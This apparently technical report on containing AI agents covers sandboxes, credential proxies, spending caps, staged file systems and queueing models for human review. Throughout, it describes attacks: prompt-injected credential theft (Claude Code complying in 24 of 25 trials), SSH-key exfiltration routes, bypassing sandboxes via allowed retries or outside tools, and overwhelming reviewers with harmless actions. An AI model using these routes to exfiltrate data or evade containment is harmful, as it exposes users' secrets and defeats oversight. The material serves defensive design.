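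A sandboxed command also has no direct connection to the internet. It has to send each request to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards the request if the site's name is on a list of allowed sites. The list starts out empty. If the site isn't on it, the command normally waits while the user decides. Programs that can't use a proxy, such as most database clients, can't connect at all.

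Reading is much less restricted. A sandboxed command can read most files on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks them. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has similar defaults. It can read files almost anywhere, but it can write only in the user's workspace and use the internet only if the user allows it.

A sandbox needs both file limits and network limits, because an agent can use a gap in one to get around the other. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to steal the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. If the sandbox limits only file writes, the agent can read the key and send it to the attacker. If it limits only the network, the agent can add the attacker's code to a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal, and that code will then run outside the sandbox with full internet access.

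Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, filters that look for suspicious content had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have helped, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

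However, the default sandbox might not have been enough. It lets commands read the credentials file, and it prompts the user to approve unfamiliar sites, but here the user was the employee who had already been tricked. A stricter setting blocks all unlisted sites without prompting. OpenAI takes a middle course for its own use of Codex. It allows the sites it expects the agent to need, blocks those it doesn't want the agent to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

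### Tools outside the boundary

An agent usually has tools besides shell commands, and these may run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, Claude can still open it with the file-reading tool unless another rule forbids that. The sandbox's list of allowed sites doesn't limit the web-fetching tool either.

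MCP servers, which connect an agent to other software such as a database or a calendar, are a larger gap. Those that run on the user's computer have the user's full access. A Docker product that runs agents inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) has the same gap, because local MCP servers that users register through Docker's gateway still run on the real computer.

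Running the whole agent inside one boundary removes most of these gaps. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares several ways to do this. The sandbox software can wrap the entire agent instead of only its commands. A container gives the agent a separate view of files and networks but shares the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and isolates the agent more strongly, but it takes more work to set up. With all of these, the agent can still damage any project folder it can write to, and if it has network access, it can leak whatever it can read.

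Developers tend to move tools back outside the sandbox when they run into practical problems. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine. When the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond at all, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept the virtual machine only for code that the agent runs. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them had to work with programs on the user's computer.

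A sandbox may also be designed to let some commands run outside it. When Anthropic's sandbox blocks a command, Claude can retry it without the sandbox, which usually triggers a permission prompt. But if the user has already allowed every command that starts with `curl`, a program for sending data over the internet, that rule also covers the retry. The command then runs with the user's full access and no prompt.

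The sandbox is also off by default. If the user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a failure should lead to less access. An organisation that wants to rely on the sandbox instead of reviewers can configure Claude Code to refuse to start without the sandbox and never retry a command outside it.

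### Credentials that can do less

A network proxy controls which services an agent can contact but not necessarily what it does there. In one attack on Cowork, hidden instructions led the agent to upload a user's files to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork has to reach to work. The files went to the attacker's account because the instructions included the attacker's access key. Anthropic fixed this by making the proxy reject any request that didn't carry the session's own credential.

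Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a service uses to decide what someone may do. The simplest way to limit them is to make them read-only. If an agent has a read-only credential for a customer database, the database rejects every change the agent requests. This protects the data from damage, but the agent can still read a customer's address and disclose it.

Many services don't offer credentials narrow enough for one task. OAuth, the usual standard for letting software act on someone's behalf, gives each token one or more scopes. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that a scope covers a type of operation, while a task usually needs one particular operation. For example, a token that permits payments may permit any payment, even if the user only asked the agent to pay one invoice.

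*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places where a system can narrow an agent's authority. For the invoice, these could work as follows:

| What the system limits | Example |
|---|---|
| The tools available | The agent has a payment tool but no tool for changing bank details |
| When it can use a tool | It can use the payment tool only at the step where it pays |
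| The details of the request | It can pay only this supplier and only the amount on the invoice |
| The data it gets back | It receives a confirmation but not the account balance |
| What it can delegate | A second agent that checks the invoice can't make payments |

Somebody has to set these limits for every task, so companies usually give employees permissions by job role instead. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task. Even a very capable agent can't misuse a credential it never received.

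This argument holds only if the software withheld the right credentials. *Authorization Architectures* warns that a task description can be ambiguous and that an attacker's text could lead the software to grant more access than the user intended. The agent may also find another credential for the same service in a file on the computer. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent has to ask for more partway through the task, and each request may interrupt a person.

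### Keeping the credential away from the agent

An agent can use a credential without holding it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks that the agent has permission to make a request, and then carries out the request. Anthropic recommends that companies running its agents use a similar arrangement, in which a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential to each outgoing request.

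Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a meaningless placeholder instead of a real token. A proxy swaps in the real token only on requests to sites the user has named. If the command prints the placeholder or sends it to an attacker, the attacker gets nothing useful. The proxy must be able to decrypt the traffic to make the swap, which makes it more security-sensitive.

This protects the credential but does little for the data it opens. The agent can still ask the proxy to delete every record if the credential allows that. So the proxy should also check what the agent is asking for. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, for example, a proxy adds the user's real GitHub token only after checking that the agent is pushing code only to the branch set up for the session.

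Credentials can also expire. Cowork's virtual machine gets a single-session token, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. A thief can't use a token that has expired or been cancelled. But a short lifetime does little to prevent quick mistakes, because an agent can delete a table in a few seconds.

### Caps on spending, volume and rate

A cap limits how much an agent can do even when every individual action is within its permissions. If each action can cost at most m, the agent can take r actions an hour and it runs for T hours before anyone checks, the largest possible loss is

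maximum loss = m × r × T.

Suppose a customer service agent can issue refunds of up to $50 each, 20 times an hour, and a manager reviews them after eight hours. The agent could lose the company $8,000 by then. The $50 limit alone can make the company feel safer than it is, because the agent can still give away $1,000 in 20 separate refunds. Adding a total budget of $500 a day would cap the daily loss at that amount.

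The company can base the budget on normal use. If the agent usually refunds $200 a day, a $500 budget will rarely stop it. If it does reach the limit, either the day is unusual or the agent is doing something wrong, and both are good reasons to involve a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends rate limits partly to expose attempts to gain extra privileges.

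Caps on volume are harder to apply to files, because a single command can delete thousands of them. The system therefore needs to count each command's effects rather than the number of commands, preferably before those effects are permanent. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this by running the agent's commands on a copy of its files. In one of their tests, a clean-up command stayed inside a folder the agent was allowed to change, so an ordinary sandbox could have let it run. Cordon counted more deletions than its limit allowed and discarded them without touching the real files.

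Caps work best on spending, because losses add up and a company can often afford a small one. They protect secrets much less, since sending a password once is enough to expose it. A limit of 20 emails an hour reduces the number of customers who receive a wrong message but doesn't protect the first 20.

### How YoloFS makes changes provisional

Restricting access doesn't protect the files an agent needs to change. A programming agent must be able to write to the project it is working on, so it can also ruin that project. One solution is to let the agent change a staged copy and update the real files only after someone accepts the changes.

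YoloFS, the system described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, does this for all of an agent's file operations on a Linux computer. Its name refers to "YOLO mode", in which users let an agent run without permission prompts. YoloFS sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary file storage, so every program the agent starts has to go through it to reach files.

When the agent changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only records the deletion and keeps the original. The agent works with its own version of the files, so it can build and test a program as if the changes were real, while the user's other programs still read the original files.

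After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try a different approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can recover them if it went back by mistake, and the user can later find out what happened.

When the agent has finished, the user can look at the combined changes and commit them, discard them or leave them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes, because YoloFS identifies which programs belong to the agent and rejects commit requests from them. Otherwise, an agent that had followed a hidden instruction could approve its own work.

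Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also has access rules. The user can allow or deny access to a file or folder, make it read-only, or ask to be consulted. A rule applies whichever command the agent uses, so the agent can't get around it by switching programs. If the user doesn't answer a request in time, YoloFS denies it.

Suppose an agent builds a program that relies on a software package containing a malicious script. When the script tries to read the user's SSH key, YoloFS asks the user about that file, and the user refuses. The script also changes a startup file, but only in the staged copy. When the command ends, the agent can see the refused request and the changed startup file, return to the snapshot from before the command, and use another package.

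Developers already use tools such as Git to save earlier versions of files, but these have gaps when an agent is involved. Git tracks only the files in a project, and usually skips those the developer has told it to ignore, which often include large files and secrets. An agent can also delete Git's history, which is kept in an ordinary folder. Chen and colleagues tested how well Git could recover from an agent's failed steps. Its ordinary commands for restoring files left a median of 73 differences, and the task couldn't continue in any of 15 trials. Adding a command that removes leftover files let the task continue in 12 of the 15. The other three failed because Git hadn't restored the files' permissions. Cordon's own rollback worked in all 15.

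OverlayFS, a standard part of Linux, can also stage changes, but it collects them in one layer. Undoing a single command requires a separate layer for each command, and in the YoloFS tests this stopped working at about 50 snapshots. YoloFS could keep hundreds of snapshots without slowing down ordinary file operations.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also reports a test of whether agents would notice damage after it happened. The researchers prepared 11 small projects and asked agents to do a routine task in each, such as cleaning up old files or checking the code for errors. The command for each task also did something destructive, such as deleting source code or overwriting settings.

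In three projects, the agent could predict the damage by reading one script. In five others, the harmful step was in a script that other files called, sometimes through three or more levels of calls. The last three used compiled programs without source code, so the agent could not easily check what they would do.

Claude Code using YoloFS noticed the damage and returned to an earlier snapshot in 8 of the 11 projects, without being told to look for anything destructive. In one case, a program meant to check code quality deleted two files, and Claude decided this was unusual for such a tool. It corrected the effects of two of the three compiled programs, whose code it couldn't read beforehand.

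In the other three projects, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which Claude took for a normal step in preparing a release. Another replaced the project's settings with defaults, which Claude judged safe. The third also changed settings, which Claude took for expected fixes. YoloFS kept all three sets of changes staged, so the user's original files were intact and the user could still reject the changes.

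Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects and asked the user first in the other. Copilot also let it happen in 10 but asked about a different project. Gemini let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in two. Codex ran each command in its sandbox, which blocked it, and then asked the user for permission to run it outside. The prompt showed the command but not its hidden effects, so the researchers didn't count it as preventing the harm.

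The results are good evidence that an agent can judge a command better from its effects than from its text. They are weaker evidence about the three cases left for the user, because the test ended before anyone reviewed them. A user would probably notice that the whole source folder was missing, but the changed settings looked reasonable to Claude and might also look reasonable to a tired user.

The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, so two deleted files were easy to spot. In a large project, an ordinary build can change thousands of files, and a harmful deletion could be one line in a very long list. Self-correction also works only if the agent is trying to do what the user wants. An agent following an attacker's instructions has no reason to reverse the attacker's changes, so only the staging protects the user in that case.

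### Drafts, delays and test accounts

Like Parallax, YoloFS can restore files but can't recall a sent email. A system can instead hold the part of an action that affects the outside world, such as sending the email, while the agent continues the rest of its task.

If the email service offers a credential that allows saving messages but not sending them, the system can use it to restrict an agent to drafts, though somebody still has to read each one.

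A delay avoids some of that reading. The system puts the message in an outbox and sends it after, say, ten minutes unless someone cancels it. Nobody has to approve the message, but the delay helps only if someone notices the problem in time. In the Illinois attack, a ten-minute delay would have run out hours before an analyst responded. Delays work better for mistakes that become apparent as the agent keeps working. If an agent quotes a price to a customer and finds two minutes later that it read the wrong row of a spreadsheet, the system can still cancel the message.

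Programming agents can propose changes instead of making them. The agent puts its code on a separate branch and asks the project's maintainers to merge it into the main version. Most teams already review code this way, so the agent's work fits into an existing process, though it gives reviewers more to do. But many projects test new branches automatically, so the agent's code may run before a person has read it. If the project is public, anyone can also read a password that the agent included by accident.

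An agent can also rehearse an action on a test account, with invented customers and no real money. Anthropic advises companies to use fake data when they first try a connector that Anthropic hasn't reviewed. A rehearsal can show that an agent would send 4,000 emails instead of 40, but it may miss problems that exist only in the real account, such as a customer who appears twice in the records. The agent's test credentials must not work on the real account, or the agent could carry out its rehearsal there by mistake.

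### Committing a whole task at once

Some harm comes from a series of actions that each look acceptable. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a fault in a company's software. It reads the system's logs, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to the engineers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each step is normal, but the logs contain a secret key, and the summary may carry it into the message.

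Cordon deals with this by treating the whole task as a transaction, which in databases is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. As the agent works, Cordon applies its file changes to a copy, which the paper calls shadow state, and puts its messages and other outside requests in an outbox. It also records what each result was based on, so it can trace the Slack message back to the log with the key in it.

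At the end, Cordon checks the task as a whole. The rule for committing a task T is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Cordon commits the task only if the task satisfies the current constraints Cₜ (what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do and what the company's policy allows), all the outside effects E are still in the outbox, and the system can still reverse the file writes W and deletions D. If the check succeeds, Cordon commits the file changes and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards both. Where the policy requires a person's approval, the request covers one action, one destination and a limited time.

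Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 multi-step tasks that each led to a harmful result, such as leaking a secret or deleting too many files. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45. Defences based on existing methods, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped it in 14, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped the harm in all 45 tasks before it took effect.

Cordon scored perfectly on 45 tasks, but it could still miss harmful tasks in real use, because Chen and colleagues designed the tests around five kinds of risk that a whole-task check is well suited to finding. They also built their own versions of the competing defences to represent each method, and the products people use may do better or worse. Cordon didn't make the agent noticeably worse at ordinary work. On parts of two standard benchmarks, the agent completed 90% and 100% of tasks with Cordon,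 compared with 87.5% and 100% without it.

Tracing where information came from could cause false blocks that those benchmarks don't reveal. A summary of a log that contains a secret counts as based on the secret, even if the summary leaves it out. If a policy forbids sending anything based on the secret outside the company, Cordon will hold even a harmless summary until a person releases it.

Holding requests also means that the agent gets no real answer to them. If it has to open a support ticket and then quote the ticket number in an email, it can't write the email while the ticket is still in the outbox. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. Its system can let the agent open the ticket immediately and close it if the task fails, while holding back anything irreversible. This depends on classifying each effect correctly, because the system will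 let through an irreversible action that someone has labeled reversible.

Cordon has a similar limit. It covers only operations whose effects it can observe, and some plugins change outside services without reporting what they did. Cordon either blocks these plugins or records that the agent has gone beyond what Cordon can undo.

### When there is no true undo

After sending a message or payment, a system can only try to make up for it with a compensating action. A refund compensates for a payment, and a cancellation for a booking. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies an older database method, the saga, to agents. A saga divides a long task into small steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If the task fails partway, the system runs these actions, normally starting with the one for the most recent step.

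For example, an agent books a flight, reserves a hotel room and then discovers that the conference is full. To cancel the room and then the flight, the system needs to have saved both booking numbers. It could instead ask the model to work out how to reverse each step, as *GoEX* sometimes did, but saved booking numbers are more reliable than the model's guess.

Compensation often leaves some harm behind. The airline may keep a fee, and someone else may have wanted the room in the meantime. If a second email corrects the first, the recipient may still have read the first. Tallam would classify actions in advance as fully compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and would allow the last group only if the policy explicitly permits it. Tallam adds that when several agents work on the same records, reversing one agent's changes may require coordination with the others, because they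 may have already acted on those changes.

A system also has to avoid repeating an outside action by accident. For example, if it crashes just after sending a payment and has no record of whether the payment went through, trying again may mean paying twice. Cordon gives each outgoing request a unique identifier so that it can detect repeats, and it resends a request only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

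Short-lived credentials can make compensation harder. The token that let an agent book a room on Monday may have expired by Wednesday, when somebody discovers the mistake. The system therefore needs a separate way to authorise the cancellation. Researchers have done little work on this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. None of them measured how well a system could reverse an agent's outside actions after its authority had ended. Many of the surveyed works were about other topics, such as memory, so the low number partly reflects the survey's scope.

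### Which harms each method limits

Most systems will need several of these methods. Disclosure is especially hard to remedy afterwards, so protection has to work before the agent reads a secret or before it sends one. The table shows what each method does by itself.

| Method | Damage to data | Disclosure of secrets | Spending | Messages to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on file writes | Confines it to the folders the agent can change | No effect | No effect | No effect |
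| Blocks on reading secret files | No effect | Protects the files on the list | Prevents use of payment details stored in them | No effect |
| Network proxy with a list of allowed sites | Protects online data on unlisted sites | Limits where secrets can go | Limits where the agent can spend | Limits which services it can use to send them |
| Read-only credential | Prevents it in that service | No effect; the agent can still read | Prevents it through that service | Prevents them through that service |
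| Credential held by a proxy | No effect unless the proxy also checks requests | Protects the credential but not the data it opens | No effect unless the proxy also checks requests | No effect unless the proxy also checks requests |
| Short-lived credential | Limits how long it can continue | Makes a stolen credential useless once it expires | Limits how long it can continue | Limits how long they can continue |
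| Cap on amount, volume or rate | Limits how many records the agent can change | Little effect; one leak is enough | Limits the total loss | Limits how many go out |
| Staged files that only the user can commit | Reversible until the user commits | No effect without separate rules on reading | No effect | No effect |
| Draft or outbox | Holds changes to online data if they go through the outbox | Holds a leak if it goes through the outbox | Holds payments until release | Holds them until release |
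| Test account | Leaves real data untouched | Safe if the test data are invented | No real money | None, if the addresses are invented |
| Compensating action | Repairs some of it | Can't reverse it, though replacing a leaked password helps | Recovers some or all of the money | Can only send a correction |

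## Which actions should run with limited reach, and which should wait for a person?

An action should usually run with limited reach if the limits would remove a larger share of its possible harm than a reviewer would catch. It should wait for a person if the limits would leave most of the harm in place and the reviewer has the time and information to judge the action. A simple model shows why, and adding a queue to it shows how the answer changes when the reviewer is busy.

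### The cost of each option

Suppose an action has probability p of being harmful and would then cause a loss L. If it runs with limited reach, a share r of that loss can still occur, and the limits have a friction cost h, which covers setup, steps that fail and time spent restoring things. A review costs c, and the reviewer catches a fraction d of harmful actions. The expected costs are

running freely: pL

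limited reach: prL + h

review: c + p(1 − d)L

The table's example is an action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10,000 of damage. A review costs $0.50, which is one minute for a reviewer who earns $30 an hour, and the limits cost $1. These values are made up. The only measured number in the table is the 13.6% catch rate, which comes from Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers.

| Option | Expected cost per action |
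|---|---|
| Run freely | $10.00 |
| Review, with a 13.6% catch rate | $9.14 |
| Review, with a 90% catch rate | $1.50 |
| Limited reach, with 10% of the harm remaining | $2.00 |
| Limited reach, with 90% of the harm remaining | $10.00 |

Human review can be one of the best options or barely better than nothing, depending on how attentive the reviewer is. The value of limited reach varies just as widely. Limits that leave 90% of the harm in place reduce expected loss by $1 but also cost $1, so they have no net benefit.

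Limited reach is cheaper than review when

1 − r > d + (h − c) / pL.

With these values, the share of harm the limits remove has to be at least five percentage points higher than the share the reviewer would catch. Removing a fifth of the harm would be enough if the reviewer did as well as the testers in Anthropic's trial, but the limits would have to remove more than 95% if the reviewer caught 90%.

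If mistakes are cheap, neither precaution is worthwhile. An action that could do only $500 of damage has an expected cost of $0.50 when run freely, which is as much as the review itself costs. If mistakes are very expensive, using both can make sense. When the possible loss is $1 million, review with a 90% catch rate brings the expected cost down to about $100, and so do limits that remove 90% of the harm. Reviewing the action and then running it within limits brings it down to $11.50, assuming the reviewer is just as good at catching the harm that the limits miss. That assumption may be optimistic, because a sandbox might contain damage to files but let through a leak, which may also be harder for a reviewer to spot.

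Blocking an action forfeits its value, so a system should block it when even the cheapest safe way of running it would cost more than it's worth. The model also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a large chance of a small one when the expected losses are the same. A company that couldn't survive losing $10 million should treat a one-in-a-million chance of that loss as worse than losing $10.

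### Waiting and false blocks

Review has two further costs. The agent's task may stop until someone answers, and reviewers refuse some harmless actions. If waiting costs w an hour, a decision takes T hours, reviewers refuse a fraction b of harmless actions and each false block costs F, then the expected cost of review is

c + wT + (1 − p)bF + p(1 − d)L.

Suppose a stalled task costs $12 an hour, a decision takes ten minutes, and reviewers refuse 3% of harmless actions, with each mistaken refusal costing $20. Waiting adds $2.00 and mistaken refusals add $0.60. Together they raise the cost of review with a 90% catch rate from $1.50 to $4.10, so limited reach is the better choice at $2.00.

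How much an agent loses by waiting depends on what else it can do. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), Wang, Liu and Wang modelled several agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person who could supply it. An agent can search its records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or ask. An agent with other work to do is sometimes better off asking sooner, because it can work while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang therefore warn against judging agents by how rarely they ask.

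Their model also includes the delay that one question causes for another. Suppose the person is available half the time, and two stalled tasks lose 4 and 1 per period of delay. The person should answer the more urgent question first, so the other task waits two extra periods on average and loses 2. With more agents, the right order can depend on which other tasks are waiting. In one example, the person should answer task A before task B, but B before A once task C joins the queue. A's agent will probably find its own answer in the records, whereas C can't be resolved without the person. Across 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for these delays had an average loss 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask.

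These questions were about missing information rather than risky actions, and the model assumes every answer is correct. But permission prompts compete for a person's attention in the same way, so each agent's prompt also delays the other agents. Limited reach can reduce the time lost to waiting, even when a person still has to decide. An agent that needs to delete a folder could ask for permission, move the folder to a holding area, and keep working until the answer arrives.

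### How long a decision takes

The ten-minute delay in the example comes from the simplest standard model of a queue with random arrivals, known as M/M/1. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour. One reviewer handles them in order at an average rate of μ an hour, and some reviews take longer than others. The average time from arrival to decision is

T = 1 / (μ − λ).

If a reviewer can handle 60 requests an hour and receives 54, a request waits nine minutes on average and then takes one minute to review, for a total of ten. Anthropic reported that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The same reduction in requests here would cut the average total to about 70 seconds, nearly all of it review.

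| Requests an hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 48.6 (10% fewer than 54) | 81% | 5 minutes 16 seconds |
| 27 (50% fewer) | 45% | 1 minute 49 seconds |
| 8.64 (84% fewer) | 14% | 1 minute 10 seconds |

Most of the reduction in delay comes from the first review requests removed. Cutting requests by 10% nearly halves the delay, while going from a 50% cut to an 84% cut shortens it by only another 39 seconds. A team with a busy reviewer can therefore start with the few types of action that are easiest to contain.

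In the model, the queue keeps growing at 60 requests an hour or more, so the average delay never stabilizes. The ten agents in the earlier example sent one reviewer 120 requests an hour, so they would have to cut their requests by more than half for the queue to settle. An 84% cut would bring the average delay down to about 88 seconds.

Unlike in this model, real agents often send requests in bursts, which lengthens delays, and send nothing new while stalled, which shortens them. The requests that remain after an 84% cut are also likely to be the harder ones. If each takes three minutes to review instead of one, the average time to a decision is a little over five minutes, and about half of the saving is lost.

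A shorter queue also makes review a better option for the actions that still need it. In the example, cutting the wait to 70 seconds lowers its cost from $2.00 to $0.23. Review with a 90% catch rate then costs $2.33 in total, close to the $2.00 for limited reach.

### Does a shorter queue make reviewers more careful?

Reviewers who handle fewer requests might also catch a larger share of the harmful ones, which could be worth more than the time saved. In the example, raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 50% would save $3.64 per review.

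Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews. After that, the catch rate drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

d(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of reviews so far. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With C set to 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system escalated everything, but only 42% got through when it escalated 64% of actions and let the rest run.

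Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed decline, so it can't show that real reviewers behave this way. If they do, an attacker could exploit them by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the harmful one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack didn't start to work until there were about 100 harmless actions. Turan's system could only escalate an action or let it run freely. Adding limited reach as a third option would have made the actions it didn't escalate less dangerous.

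Some evidence suggests that real people's performance declines. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists' rate of correctly recalling patients fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammograms. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code written by agents, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% as reviewers gained experience, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved. However, the agents' code may have improved, or the reviewers may have learned when to trust it. Their reviews also took longer to arrive, which could reflect a growing backlog.

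These studies cover how much a person has already reviewed, not how many requests are waiting. The two often go together, but shortening the queue also changes what is in it. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and limited reach removes 84% of requests, all of them harmless, then one in 160 of the rest is harmful. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so this might help, although one in 160 is still rare. But in Yan's study, participants whose advance rules reduced their prompts didn't become reliably stricter about the prompts they still saw.

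An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning reviewers long or short queues with the same mix of requests and planting harmful actions in both. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting mistakes like this, which it calls habituation testing, and having the system block them before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. Experimenters would also need to count how often reviewers block harmless actions.

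The experiment would need about 530 planted actions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 20%, assuming each reviewer sees only one planted action.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

Chow studied this kind of choice in 1970, working out when a system that sorts things into categories should decline to answer. This is now known as the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no question. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and k for declining, the system should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − k, no when it is below k, and decline in between. With k = 0.2, it answers only when one of the two answers has a probability above 80%.

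Under Chow's rule, an agent's action would run if harm is unlikely, be blocked if harm is likely, and go to a person otherwise. But the rule assigns the same penalty to every referral, regardless of how good the person is or how many cases are already waiting.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for scheduling meetings. LookOut could act, ask or do nothing, depending on how likely it was that the user wanted help. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that LookOut's design didn't account for a user who fails to answer in time, and that the choice is more complicated when waiting does harm.

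Later work on "learning to defer", which Zhang and colleagues trace to papers from 2018 and 2020, takes the person's ability into account. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine people and machines, writes the loss as

(1 − ρ) × machine's cost + ρ × person's cost,

where ρ is 1 if the system defers to the person and 0 if it doesn't. The system learns from past cases where each of them does better. It can then keep a case that the machine finds difficult if the person would do even worse. A permission prompt that shows a command but not its effects may be one of these cases.

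Much of this work still assumed that a reviewer was always available, but *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each person can judge in a given period, such as a day. A reviewer who can handle the average load over a month may still get too many cases on a single day.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) added a queue of posts waiting for review. They note that Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and had about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts for each reviewer. Their algorithm sends a post for review only if the weighted loss that review could avoid exceeds the estimated loss from the delay. It estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so it becomes more selective as the queue grows. A fixed risk threshold sends too many posts for review at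 busy times and too few at quiet ones.

Lykouris and Weng also question the common practice of reviewing the posts whose average risk is closest to the borderline. Review helps more when posts that look alike to the software vary widely in how harmful they are, because a person can tell them apart. The database deletions discussed earlier are a good example for agents.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derived a similar rule for answers from a language model. If a wrong answer costs e and the model is right with probability a at its current level of confidence, the system should defer when

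e(1 − a) > M(b),

where M(b) is the full cost of adding a case to a queue that already has b cases in it. If no more cases arrive, adding one to a queue of nine causes ten times as much waiting as adding one to an empty queue.

They assume that the experts are always right, which would be a serious mistake with permission prompts. A review prevents only the harm that the reviewer catches, so an agent should escalate an action when pdL, the expected harm that review would prevent, exceeds the threshold M(b). At a 13.6% catch rate, an action has to be about seven times as risky to justify review as it would with a perfect reviewer.

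Under all of these rules, the system either acts or hands the decision to a person. *Vision* (2026), a paper about assistants that act without being asked, calls for a wider range of responses, such as offering a suggestion or choosing a reversible alternative, but doesn't test the idea. In the cost model, the reversible alternative is acting with limited reach. This is useful because its cost doesn't depend on the length of the review queue unless someone has to review the result.

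### When nobody knows the probability of harm

All these methods need an estimate of how likely an action is to be harmful or wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only when the estimated probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off.

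A system doesn't always need the exact probability of harm, only whether it is above or below the threshold. But the thresholds for agents' actions can be extremely low. In the example, limits that remove 90% of the harm are better than running freely once the probability of harm exceeds about 1 in 9,000. Few teams have enough data to tell whether the probability for a type of action is above or below that.

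Suppose a team has records of 1,000 similar actions, one of which was harmful. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of harm runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. If a harmful action costs $10,000, the expected cost of running one such action without restrictions could be anywhere from $0.25 to $56.

The records may also be misleading. Saketos and colleagues point out that their system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only when it defers. If the first few reviews of some type of case go well, the system may overestimate its accuracy, stop deferring those cases and never get the feedback that would correct the estimate. Their method avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so it defers more often at the start. Limited reach could provide some of the missing evidence without using a reviewer's time, because a contained action still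 runs and the system can record its effects. But it wouldn't reveal harm the system doesn't record.

People may not agree on which actions are too risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions from three points of view. The "cautious" reviewer labeled 45 of them safe, and the "pragmatic" one labeled 87 safe. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

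An attacker may also be able to change the estimate. AWS warns against relying on a language model to classify risk if it has read the same untrusted content as the agent, because that content could lead it to mark a dangerous request as safe. AWS recommends fixed rules as the final authority.

### Sorting actions by reversibility

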